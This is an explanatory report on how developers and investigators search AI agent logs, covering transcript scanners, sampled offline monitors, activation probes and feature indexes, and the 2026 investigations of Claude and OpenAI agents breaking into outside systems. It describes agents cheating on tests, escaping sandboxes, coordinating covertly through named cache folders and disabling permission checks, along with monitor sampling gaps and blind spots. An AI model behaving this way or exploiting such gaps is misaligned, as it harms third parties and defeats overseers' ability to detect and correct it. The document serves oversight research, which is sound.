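Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, has built AI tools that read transcripts and used them to find and fix cases of cheating in its own evaluations, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. Cheating can be harder to recognise than refusal, because an agent that copies a flag from a website submits the same string as one that works it out. Dubois and colleagues recommend adding the intended solution to the log before the scanner reads it, so that the scanner can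 compare that solution with what the agent did. When the scanner finds a loophole, evaluators can change the task or remove the tool that made the cheating possible.

### Filters, text patterns and model readers

The easiest way to search logs is to filter them by metadata. *Running Scout Scans* describes how this works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Researchers can select runs by model, agent type or score, and can shuffle the results and take the first hundred. High-scoring runs are a sensible place to start looking for cheating, and refusals are more likely among low-scoring runs. But a filter can find only what a metadata field records, so it can't find runs where an agent lied about its progress unless an earlier scan looked for lies and stored the results.

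Pattern matching searches text for fixed strings. It is quick and gives the same answer every time. It works very well for software messages such as "command not found", because their wording hardly varies. It works less well for text written by models, as the refusal study showed, and it can also match too much. An example in *Inspect Scout*, Meridian Labs' documentation for a free transcript-analysis tool, looks for leaked secrets by searching for "password", "secret" and "token". Because "token" is also a common word for a piece of text in a language model, this search could flag many harmless messages.

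Reviewers can also have a language model read every transcript. Inspect Scout, which AISI developed with Meridian Labs, lets a reviewer write a question in ordinary language and choose the form of the answer, such as yes or no, a number or a category. Each answer comes with an explanation and references to particular messages so a person can check it. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists some ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model knew it was being tested, and attempts to use tools that weren't available.

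A model that reads transcripts can find refusals however they are worded and can connect events that are far apart. Its main limitation is the amount of reading required. By default, Scout reads 25 transcripts at a time. If each took a minute, the 1,247 transcripts in the refusal study would take 50 minutes, and 10 million would take about nine months. A reviewer can raise the limit to finish sooner, but the total amount of reading stays the same.

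Model readers also make their own kinds of mistakes. Dubois and colleagues report that these models sometimes describe something that plainly isn't in the transcript, and recommend making them cite the relevant lines. They may also overlook events in the middle of a long text, or favour longer answers or the work of similar models. One remedy is to run several methods on the same logs and have people read the cases where the results differ.

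A reader can also miss things because the software leaves out part of the transcript. By default, the Scout function that turns a transcript into text for a custom scanner omits system messages, which usually contain the operator's standing instructions. If an agent breaks a rule that appears only in a system message, the reader will see what the agent did but not the rule.

METR runs Scout across its whole collection of evaluations, and its documentation shows how hard it is to be sure a scan covered everything. Researchers can scan every evaluation they have permission to read, so two people running the same search may be searching different collections. The software lists the evaluations it skipped because their import had not finished, but it only counts those it skipped because they used a model the researcher can't access. Some models are not allowed to read certain other models' transcripts,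 so the software can also divide one search between several scanner models. According to the advice of Dubois and colleagues, each of these scanner models needs its own validation.

METR offers a stricter option for searches that must be complete. The researcher supplies a list of up to five million transcripts. The scan does not start if any of them is unavailable, and if a problem arises later, the scan fails instead of covering fewer transcripts without warning.

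### Combining queries with reading

Many questions require both filtering the logs and reading them. To find out why a new model does worse than the old one, for example, a reviewer first has to find the tasks on which it got worse, then read the logs from those tasks. Transluce, which develops the transcript-analysis tool Docent, has a feature for this called Analysis Plans. Each plan is a short program that alternates between database queries and readings by a language model. The reviewer describes the investigation, and a coding agent writes the plan.

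In an example from Docent's documentation, a query selects 100 transcripts. A model then reads each one separately and answers a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist and why. Another query collects the 100 answers in a list, and a model sorts them by root cause in a final reading. The number of rows a query returns determines the number of model calls, so the reviewer can see the likely cost in advance. The reviewer can also require approval before each reading runs. Docent stores the results of each step, so if the reviewer adds a step later, only the new one has to run.

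Transluce used the tool to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The query selected tasks on which the newer model did worse, and the reader compared failed runs with successful runs on the same task. This design is better than reading only the failures, because a mistake that also appears in the successful runs probably didn't cause the failure.

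Docent produces a report that cites the runs behind each claim, but Transluce explains that each step can cite only the material it received directly. For example, a step that sorted 100 summaries can cite the summaries but not the transcripts behind them, so a reviewer who doubts a claim has to trace it back through the plan. The citations also don't show whether the first query left out runs that contradict the report, so the conclusion can be wrong even if every citation is accurate.

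### Finding what nobody thought to ask

Anthropic built a system called Clio, described in December 2024, to learn how people were using its Claude models. Unlike the methods above, which all start from a question, Clio does not require analysts to decide in advance what to look for. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Clio then computes an embedding for each summary and groups similar summaries into clusters. A model names and describes each cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with broad topics and work down to narrow ones. To protect privacy, Clio leaves out clusters that represent too few people.

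Clustering can reveal a pattern that no one has named yet, such as hundreds of accounts making nearly the same odd request, but it handles rare events poorly. If an agent tried to copy its own weights in one conversation out of a million, the summary of that conversation would probably end up in a large cluster about file transfers. If it formed its own cluster instead, that cluster would be too small to appear. Clustering also depends on what the summaries include. If they describe what the user wanted but not how the model went about it, the clusters will show nothing about the model's conduct.

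Anthropic has since published a privacy-preserving analysis of how people commonly use its coding agent, Claude Code, based on about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people. For failures, Transluce suggests clustering in rounds. A model identifies the main failure in each transcript, groups the failures, and divides each group again until the categories are specific enough for a developer to act on. More simply, Dubois and colleagues suggest that reviewers who already have a set of categories add one called "other" and ask the model to explain each case it puts there.

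### Monitors that run all the time

A developer whose staff use AI agents every day needs a standing monitor that reads new logs as they arrive and picks out a few for people to check, rather than waiting for someone to think of a question. Anthropic described its own monitor in a 186-page risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the report, gives the main figures. The system is "offline", meaning it reads logs after the event and cannot stop an action in progress.

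The first stage consists of two monitors, both of them Claude models. One reads only what the model wrote, while the other also reads the prompt. They cover different shares of Anthropic's internal traffic:

| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Opus 4.6, output only | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6, output only | 5% |
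| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding-agent software | Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 agent runs a week to researchers, who read them. Anthropic also began with a scan that used little compute when it searched roughly 481 million transcripts after its security incidents.

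Reading only the output means processing less text, but it leaves out what the user asked for. A command to delete a folder looks the same whether the user requested it or forbade it. The monitor that reads the prompt can tell the difference. An agent's prompt also normally contains the conversation so far, so one sampled request can include many earlier steps. This may be why roughly half of the text from agent software reaches this monitor at some point, even though it samples no category at more than 25%.

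With sampling, the chance of catching a harmful action also depends on when it happens. Suppose Anthropic samples each request independently at 0.2%, and each prompt contains the full history. If an agent does something harmful and then makes 200 more requests, there is about a 33% chance that at least one sampled prompt will include the harmful step. If it makes only 20 more, the chance is about 4%. Even then, the monitor has to recognise the step as harmful. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk all took place in the category sampled at 0.2%.

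The system did not cover all activity. In one case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start several other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

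A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 red-teaming Anthropic's monitoring system (deliberately trying to defeat it) and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Such tests can cover less than they appear to. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) includes a correction stating that the red-teaming covered only one key component of the system.

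Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (late August 2026) that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It also acknowledged that, although it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, it had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added a real-time classifier. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An offline monitor can't prevent harm in this way, but it can take into account what the agent did next.

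### The people who read the results

A monitor's flag is useful only if the reviewer judges it correctly. Anthropic also uses automated monitors to check its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for flaws that would reward cheating. In some cases a human reviewer dismissed a correct flag as a false alarm, so the flawed environment stayed in training longer than it should have. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its staff could check them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. More precise monitors would also help, because reviewers who see mostly false alarms may come to expect them.

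Outside specialist teams, most people who oversee agents are their users. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who used coding agents at work. The developers set limits on agents in advance, planned tasks with them, sometimes watched them work, and reviewed what they produced. They talked most about the final review. Few paid much attention to the agent's logs. Most never chose to look at its reasoning while it worked, and those who did usually just glanced at it. The developers noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, which a metadata filter could also detect.

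Dhanorkar and colleagues think the developers could do without close monitoring because they divided their work into small tasks that agents finished quickly. If so, people who give agents longer tasks have more reason to look at the logs. The logs are not always reliable, though. One developer estimated that agents were wrong about their own reasons 10% of the time, while sounding as confident as usual.

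During the final review, the developers found agents' code difficult to read because they hadn't written it. Whenever an agent fixed one problem, they felt they had to check everything again in case it had changed something else. They read more carefully when more was at stake. One approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

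Many developers took shortcuts to save time. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and others read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. These findings come from interviews in July and August 2025 with a small group of experienced users, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers were describing their own behavior, so the interviews can't establish how many errors the shortcuts let through. Software could check at least the assumption that the agent followed its plan, since Dubois and colleagues include a mismatch between an agent's plan and its actions among the signals that a scanner can look for.

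## Can a model's internal activations help rank its logs?

Keywords, embeddings and model readers all work from the text of a log. A developer that runs its own model can also use the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each produces 8,192 numbers per token. These numbers carry information about the text so far, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to detect one property from them.

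### From activations to a score

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, which gives a score for one token. The simplest way to score a whole transcript is to average over its tokens:

score = σ(*b* + (1/*S*) Σₛ θ · *a*ₛ)

Here *S* is the number of tokens, *a*ₛ is the list of activations for token *s* at a chosen layer, θ is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. During training, software adjusts θ and *b* until transcripts labelled relevant score close to 1 and the others close to 0. The reviewer can then sort new transcripts by score and read the highest-scoring ones first.

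Averaging is one way to *pool* the token scores, but it works badly for long logs. Suppose ordinary tokens score −2, and ten tokens in which an agent plans a theft score 5. In a log of 100,000 tokens, the average is −1.9993, almost the same as the −2 for a harmless log. The maximum is 5, but a harmless log with one stray token at 5 has the same maximum. A compromise is to average over every stretch of ten neighbouring tokens and keep the highest result, which is 5 for the log with the theft and −1.3 for the one with the stray token. Other probes take a weighted average over the whole log. An attention probe, for example, learns a second list of weights that determines how much each token counts.

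At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of these probes learned only from short prompts. The researchers then hid harmful requests among code in prompts of up to about a million tokens:

| How the probe pools | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
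|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens, from 20 sets of weights | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The last row shows the opposite danger, which is flagging harmless text because it is long. A maximum can rise but never fall as a text gets longer, and the researchers had set the cutoffs on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but took 22 times the resources.

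### Probes compared with language-model monitors

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared how well probes and language models recognise "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's output could have serious consequences. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, and the researchers removed any that were ambiguous or that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "minor". They tested on six outside datasets, including medical notes, tool use and posts about mental health. GPT-4o labelled these too, and half the conversations in each test set were high-stakes.

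The probes used activations from layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B. Their average AUROC was above 0.91, meaning a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation outscored a randomly chosen low-stakes one more than 91% of the time. They performed about as well as language-model monitors with about 8 to 12 billion parameters. When the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe found 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model found 55%. In a large collection where high-stakes conversations are rare, false alarms at that rate would still far outnumber real finds, so neither method could reliably decide by itself which conversations are high-stakes.

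The probes' advantage is that they need far less computation. An attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas an 8-billion-parameter monitor needs about 16 billion, a million times as many. The probe's figure assumes that the monitored model has already produced the activations while answering the user.

McKenzie and colleagues therefore also tested a cascade. They sent the conversations closest to the middle of the probe's ranking to a language model and averaged its scores with the probe's. For the same performance, this typically took a half to a third as much compute as running the language model on everything. One monitor did as well when run on 40% of the conversations as when run on all of them. Choosing the middle of the ranking is sensible when half the conversations are relevant, because the probe's classifications are least certain there. If only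 one log in 100,000 is relevant, the middle is almost all ordinary logs, and an overseer should send the top of the ranking to the language model instead.

The probe also made mistakes that a human reader would not. It rated a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" with a food delivery as high-stakes, and its rating changed when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could also rate text about "responsible money laundering" too low. A high score is a reason to read a log, but the reader still has to establish what happened.

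Labelled examples from the setting where a probe will be used improve it considerably. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the test settings improved their probes, and that with more examples the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. They did not give their fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, which might have improved those models too.

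### Probes in production

Anthropic uses a probe as the first stage of a system for stopping people from using Claude to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). The probe uses activations from all of Claude's layers and scores each exchange as Claude writes. If the score passes a threshold, a language model fine-tuned for the task also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight.

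Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on for further checking, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the exchanges the probe sent on. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as an earlier design in which a language model checked every exchange, and an eighth as much as a cascade whose first stage was a small language model.

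The probe and the language model also complement each other. On attack attempts collected from red-teamers, their scores were less correlated than those of two language models, so combining a probe with a small language model blocked more attacks than combining two language models.

These traffic figures measure how much work the probe saves, but not how many harmful exchanges were in the 94.5% it let through. The evidence on misses comes from red-teamers, who found one serious weakness in the full system in about 198,000 attempts.

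Google has also deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Both the improvement and the saving are approximate, because the error bars overlap and the paper gives the share of prompts passed to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Their error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which is reasonable for a product that might block its users, but an overseer trying to find every case would want different weights.

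Probes did worse on disguised requests. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, the probe chosen for further testing missed 42% of them, compared with 21% for Flash.

### Searching old logs

Both companies' probes work while the model is running. If the operator keeps each score, reviewers can later sort the logs by it with almost no extra computation. But a stored score measures only what the probe was trained to detect. If investigators want to look for something else after an incident, they need a new probe and the activations to run it on.

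Storing activations takes far more space than storing text. At two bytes per number, one layer of Llama 3.3 70B produces about 16 kilobytes per token. The billion tokens of the hacking evaluation described earlier would take up 16 terabytes for one layer and 1.3 petabytes for all 80. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month. At $10 per 414 gigabytes, storing activations for the hacking evaluation would cost about $400 a month for one layer and about $32,000 for all 80.

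The number of layers also explains why the two companies train their probes differently. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk, since their probes use a single layer. Anthropic's probes use many layers, so its researchers generate the activations afresh during training.

An operator can store much less by averaging the activations over each chunk of text. Because a linear probe only multiplies and adds, its score for a chunk's average activations equals the average of its scores for the chunk's tokens. With chunks of 500 tokens, the activations from one layer in the hacking evaluation would shrink to about 33 gigabytes, and reviewers could still apply any new linear probe to them. But reviewers would lose the scores of individual tokens, so they could miss a brief event that barely changes its chunk's average score.

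The operator can instead store only the text and run it through the model again. For Llama 3.3 70B, this takes about 140 billion operations per token, nearly nine times as many as having an 8-billion-parameter monitor read the log. A probe that needs this rerun therefore takes more compute than a small monitor, but the operator can run hundreds of probes on the same activations with little extra compute. Rerunning also requires the original model and the complete input, so an outside investigator who receives only transcripts usually can't do it.

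### Probes outside their training data

A developer looking for deception can't collect thousands of real cases, so researchers usually train deception probes on artificial ones. Researchers disagree about whether these probes work on other kinds of data. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 2025 deception probe. On a set of role-playing examples, the reproduced probe found 86.7% of the deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes trained with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' default prompts did poorly across a wider range of deception datasets. The paper attributes this to the datasets containing very different kinds of deception and to probes picking up accidental patterns in their training data.

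Style is one such pattern. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained only on neutrally worded examples failed after trivial changes of style, but probes trained on four styles also worked on styles absent from their training data. These probes responded to whether the model had been told to deceive, and could not distinguish successful deception from failed deception. A high score is therefore a sign that the model was told to deceive, and an overseer has to read the log to see what it did.

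More training data may solve part of the problem. *Telling FIBS* (2026) found that larger probes with more training data could detect sabotage by agents in two test environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, after training on a dataset of falsehoods. The probes outperformed every text monitor that saw only the agents' actions, at a fraction of the cost. The paper warns that false alarms could be a problem in practice.

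*AgentDecept* (2026) shows how large that problem can be. The paper ran transcripts of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied a probe to that model's activations. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.979 for falsification, but at a false-alarm rate of 2% per harmless turn it caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. If false alarms were independent, a 2% rate would produce at least one in about 64% of harmless runs with 50 turns.

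### Features as an index

A probe needs a question and labelled examples. A *sparse autoencoder* needs neither, because it learns to break activations down into a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active on any one token. For a list of activations *x*, it computes feature strengths *f* and then tries to rebuild *x* from them:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁),  *x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the constants *b*₁ and *b*₂ so that *x̂* is close to *x* while most entries of *f* are zero. Many of the resulting features respond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of dogs.

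Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, turned these features into an index. They ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest strength that each of 65,536 features reached. To label a feature, a language model compares ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't. Reviewers can then look up the texts in which a feature is active, as they would look up a word in an inverted index. Llama only has to process the text, so the method also works on logs from closed models, though the features then describe the text and not the internal state of the model that wrote it.

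To answer a query, the software finds features with matching labels and ranks texts by how strongly those features activate. Jiang and colleagues tested this on six collections of 10,000 texts each, with queries about properties such as tone or reasoning style. The method generally matched or beat ordinary text embeddings and BM25, even when those methods used queries expanded by a language model. It did best on text written by models, and combining it with the strongest embedding method worked better than either alone. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the feature index returned one in which the model kept repeating the same French phrase.

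Overseers often want this kind of result, but the texts in these tests were all under 2,048 tokens, much shorter than most agent runs. Building the index also takes more computation than computing ordinary embeddings, because a large model has to process every text once.

Feature labels can also be poor or missing. Jiang and colleagues relabelled the most important features in some of their analyses because the original labels could be poor. They also found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features, possibly because the supplier had removed many of the harmful ones, which a safety reviewer is likely to need. A feature can also fail to fire on text that fits its label because a more specific feature fires instead. Searching for "refusal" could then miss refusals that the autoencoder represents separately, such as those on medical grounds.

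Software can also use features to compare two collections without a query, by counting how often each feature fires in each collection and listing the largest differences. Jiang and colleagues used this method to find that Grok-4's responses include questions about ambiguities more often than those of nine other leading models. Comparing the collections directly with language models cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences.

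Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to logs from training runs in which a model played the board game Diplomacy. They cut the transcripts into overlapping chunks, stored about 6 billion feature strengths, and looked for features that became more or less common during training. From these features they found, among other things, that the model had begun to adopt a Napoleonic persona and to switch languages mid-conversation.

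To check such findings, Yan and colleagues asked language models which of two excerpts came from later in training, with and without a finding as a hint. Hints helped significantly for 45% of the findings based on single features and 90% of those based on groups of similar features. They helped for only three of the 14 findings (21%) from a language model that had summarised the logs, although experts had rated those findings highly. The test probably favoured the features, because some excerpts came from passages where the feature had fired. In studies with people, Yan and colleagues found that even features that seemed interesting and helpful could be "worse than useless" as hints.

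## How have developers and investigators searched logs after incidents?

In the summer of 2026, several organisations searched their stored logs for break-ins that had gone unnoticed while the agents were running. They searched mainly with text patterns and language models. Anthropic also examined activations, but only after finding the incidents, to help judge whether its models believed what they wrote.

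### Anthropic's first search

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

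The company stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day and had identified three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems while working on a challenge from Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, because four runs of one evaluation attacked the same organisation. A scanner that wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand would have raised about 141 false alarms along with these six. A team could check that many, although the six runs were long, at roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each.

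Anthropic had to find the incidents in its own records. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have alerted it. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July and dated the earliest incidents to April.

### Where the first search failed

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents, Anthropic came across a set that the July search had missed, also from runs with internet access. It scanned these transcripts and found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed this on 9 September.

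Anthropic says it relied on an "agentic search" because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The term usually means that an AI agent decides which queries to run and which results to follow up, instead of applying the same check to every record. This saves time, but the agent can miss a whole group of records if its queries don't cover them.

Anthropic most likely missed the January transcript in July because it didn't include it in the search, not because a person or model misjudged it. Anthropic describes the 141,006 runs as those in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and the missed ones as a set that "also turned out to have internet access". It discovered that set in August and only then scanned it.

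Anthropic's wording could also mean that the missed transcripts were among the 141,006 and the agent skipped them while searching. Anthropic's summary of the search does not include the agent's instructions or the number of transcripts it missed. In either case, a more careful reader at the end of the process would not have found the January transcript, because it did not reach that stage.

Choosing runs by whether they could have had internet access is also risky. The incidents happened because Anthropic and Irregular were wrong about which environments were sealed. If the July search relied on records of how each environment was supposed to work, it could have repeated that mistake. Choosing runs by evidence of a connection in the transcript is safer.

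By 24 July, investigators could also have widened the search to every run in Irregular's environments, where all three known incidents had occurred. The fourth had occurred there too, so this search would have included the January transcript, provided the metadata recorded who built each environment. Investigators can use this approach whenever their first finds share a feature, but it will miss cases that lack that feature.

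The rush also affected how Anthropic interpreted the transcripts it found. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. By September, after rerunning the models from points in the transcripts and changing the evidence they saw, Anthropic had concluded that the reasoning was biased. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. The reassessment took almost seven weeks, compared with two days to find the first three incidents.

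### The wider search

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic extended its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many non-cyber evaluations, training environments and logs from subagents (agents that other agents launch to do part of a task).

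The first stage of this search looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and, according to Anthropic, "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

This is much better evidence than the July search provided. The first stage applied the same check to everything in the collection, so it did not depend on an agent deciding where to look. It also covered work unrelated to hacking, where an agent might still reach the internet and cause harm.

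Even so, Anthropic's conclusion applies only to cases that were in the collection, that the first stage flagged and that Claude then recognised as serious. The second stage did not cover the other 472 million or so transcripts. For example, if an agent reached the outside world through a company server that fetches software packages, its transcript might show only the server's internal address. Anthropic's summary gives only examples of the signs used in the first stage, so it is unclear whether that stage would flag such a transcript.

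Claude's review could have missed cases too. Dubois and colleagues warn that models reviewing text may favour the work of similar models, and Claude was judging transcripts of other Claude models. Anthropic also found that the reasoning in one of the four incidents would have misled a new monitor it was testing. The large scan caught that incident, but Anthropic already knew about all four when it ran the scan, so finding them again is little evidence of how many unknown cases it would catch.

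The phrase "similar or worse severity" also doesn't rule out less serious cases. Claude might have opened an outside website against instructions, or tried and failed to break into a system. An overseer who wants to know how often agents leave their test environments would need to count these cases too.

The figure of four excludes an incident that AISI reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic left that incident out of its assessment and plans to examine it separately. Either the wider search did not include AISI's transcripts, or Anthropic judged the incident less severe than the four it counted.

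METR's investigation could provide an independent check. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. The agreement ran for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November 2026, and two other METR publications on Anthropic should not be mistaken for them:

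- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.
- METR's report of 5 November covers how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

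### Selecting the records of the Hugging Face attack

METR had already investigated the OpenAI incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Because the investigators knew that an attack had taken place, their task was to reconstruct what hundreds of agents had done, and why, from a very large body of records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

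OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit a given software weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through Artifactory, a server from which they could install software packages. They left messages for one another by creating folders in its cache, which became the main "message board" for the attack.

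OpenAI's copy of that part of the cache contained about 20 million files and folders. The agents had started the names of their messages with "zz" so that they appeared first when sorted in reverse alphabetical order. The investigators selected the names that began with "zz", which left 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files, which the investigators pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

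A selection this simple could have missed messages that didn't follow the convention. To check, the investigators worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine the other 18.8 million entries. They concluded that these were not intentional communication, although a random sample suggested that over 90% related to cheating on hacking tasks. The entries without "zz" would therefore have been highly relevant to a search for cheating, though not to a search for messages.

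Choosing the agents' transcripts was harder. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses and of the weaknesses the agents had exploited. This is a good way to find attackers, but it can give a misleading picture of the agents as a whole, because those that used the message board without joining the attack are less likely to match.

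After the investigators raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI ran a different search for the third visit. It selected ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July that contained the text "github-remote-cache/zz", which combines the name of the message board's location with the prefix. This search returned 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The first search had found roughly a hundred transcripts that this one did not, bringing the total to about 1,300.

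The larger collection changed what the investigators understood. They first thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, referred to a stage of one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to other agents. They had run some of their earlier experiments on only the smaller collection and could not repeat them on the full one.

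### Checking what was missing

Wijk and colleagues then tested how complete their transcripts were. They randomly sampled 100 messages from the board, excluding files, and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps or ended early, the collection contained only a little over 90% of that activity.

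This check worked because the messages and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. A message whose author did not appear in any transcript would reveal that a transcript was missing, which a search of the transcripts alone could not do. Anthropic may also have had a second source in its network logs, which it acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed more thoroughly. Comparing them with the transcripts might reveal connections that a text search had missed.

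A sample of 100 messages can support only a rough estimate. Even if the investigators had traced all 100, up to about 3% of all messages could still have come from agents missing from the collection, at the usual 95% confidence level. The check also covers only posts on the main board, so it would miss agents that read messages but never posted, and agents that communicated only by other means.

The agents also communicated through other parts of Artifactory and exchanged some files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through Artifactory. The estimate fits what the investigators saw, but they did not examine it carefully. Their scans suggested that communication outside Artifactory was a small minority of the total.

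The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times, with no times for individual actions, which made it hard to work out who had influenced whom. OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to recover them all. The investigators therefore estimated the missing times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

### Reading with the help of AI agents

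Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. If the average was five million, the collection came to 6.5 billion tokens, which would take one person about 160 working years to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large groups of other agents. OpenAI eventually let them process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read a collection of that size in about 16 minutes.

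They estimate that they used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models), which OpenAI provided for free. That is about $300 per transcript, although the credits also covered other analysis. At the same rate, the 9.2 million transcripts in the second stage of Anthropic's search would have cost nearly $3 billion. Most of those transcripts were probably much shorter, but the comparison shows why a search for unknown incidents has to be shallower than an investigation of a known one.

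The AI agents read quickly but unreliably. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that often failed to highlight the most important findings, so checking their work also required searching through it.

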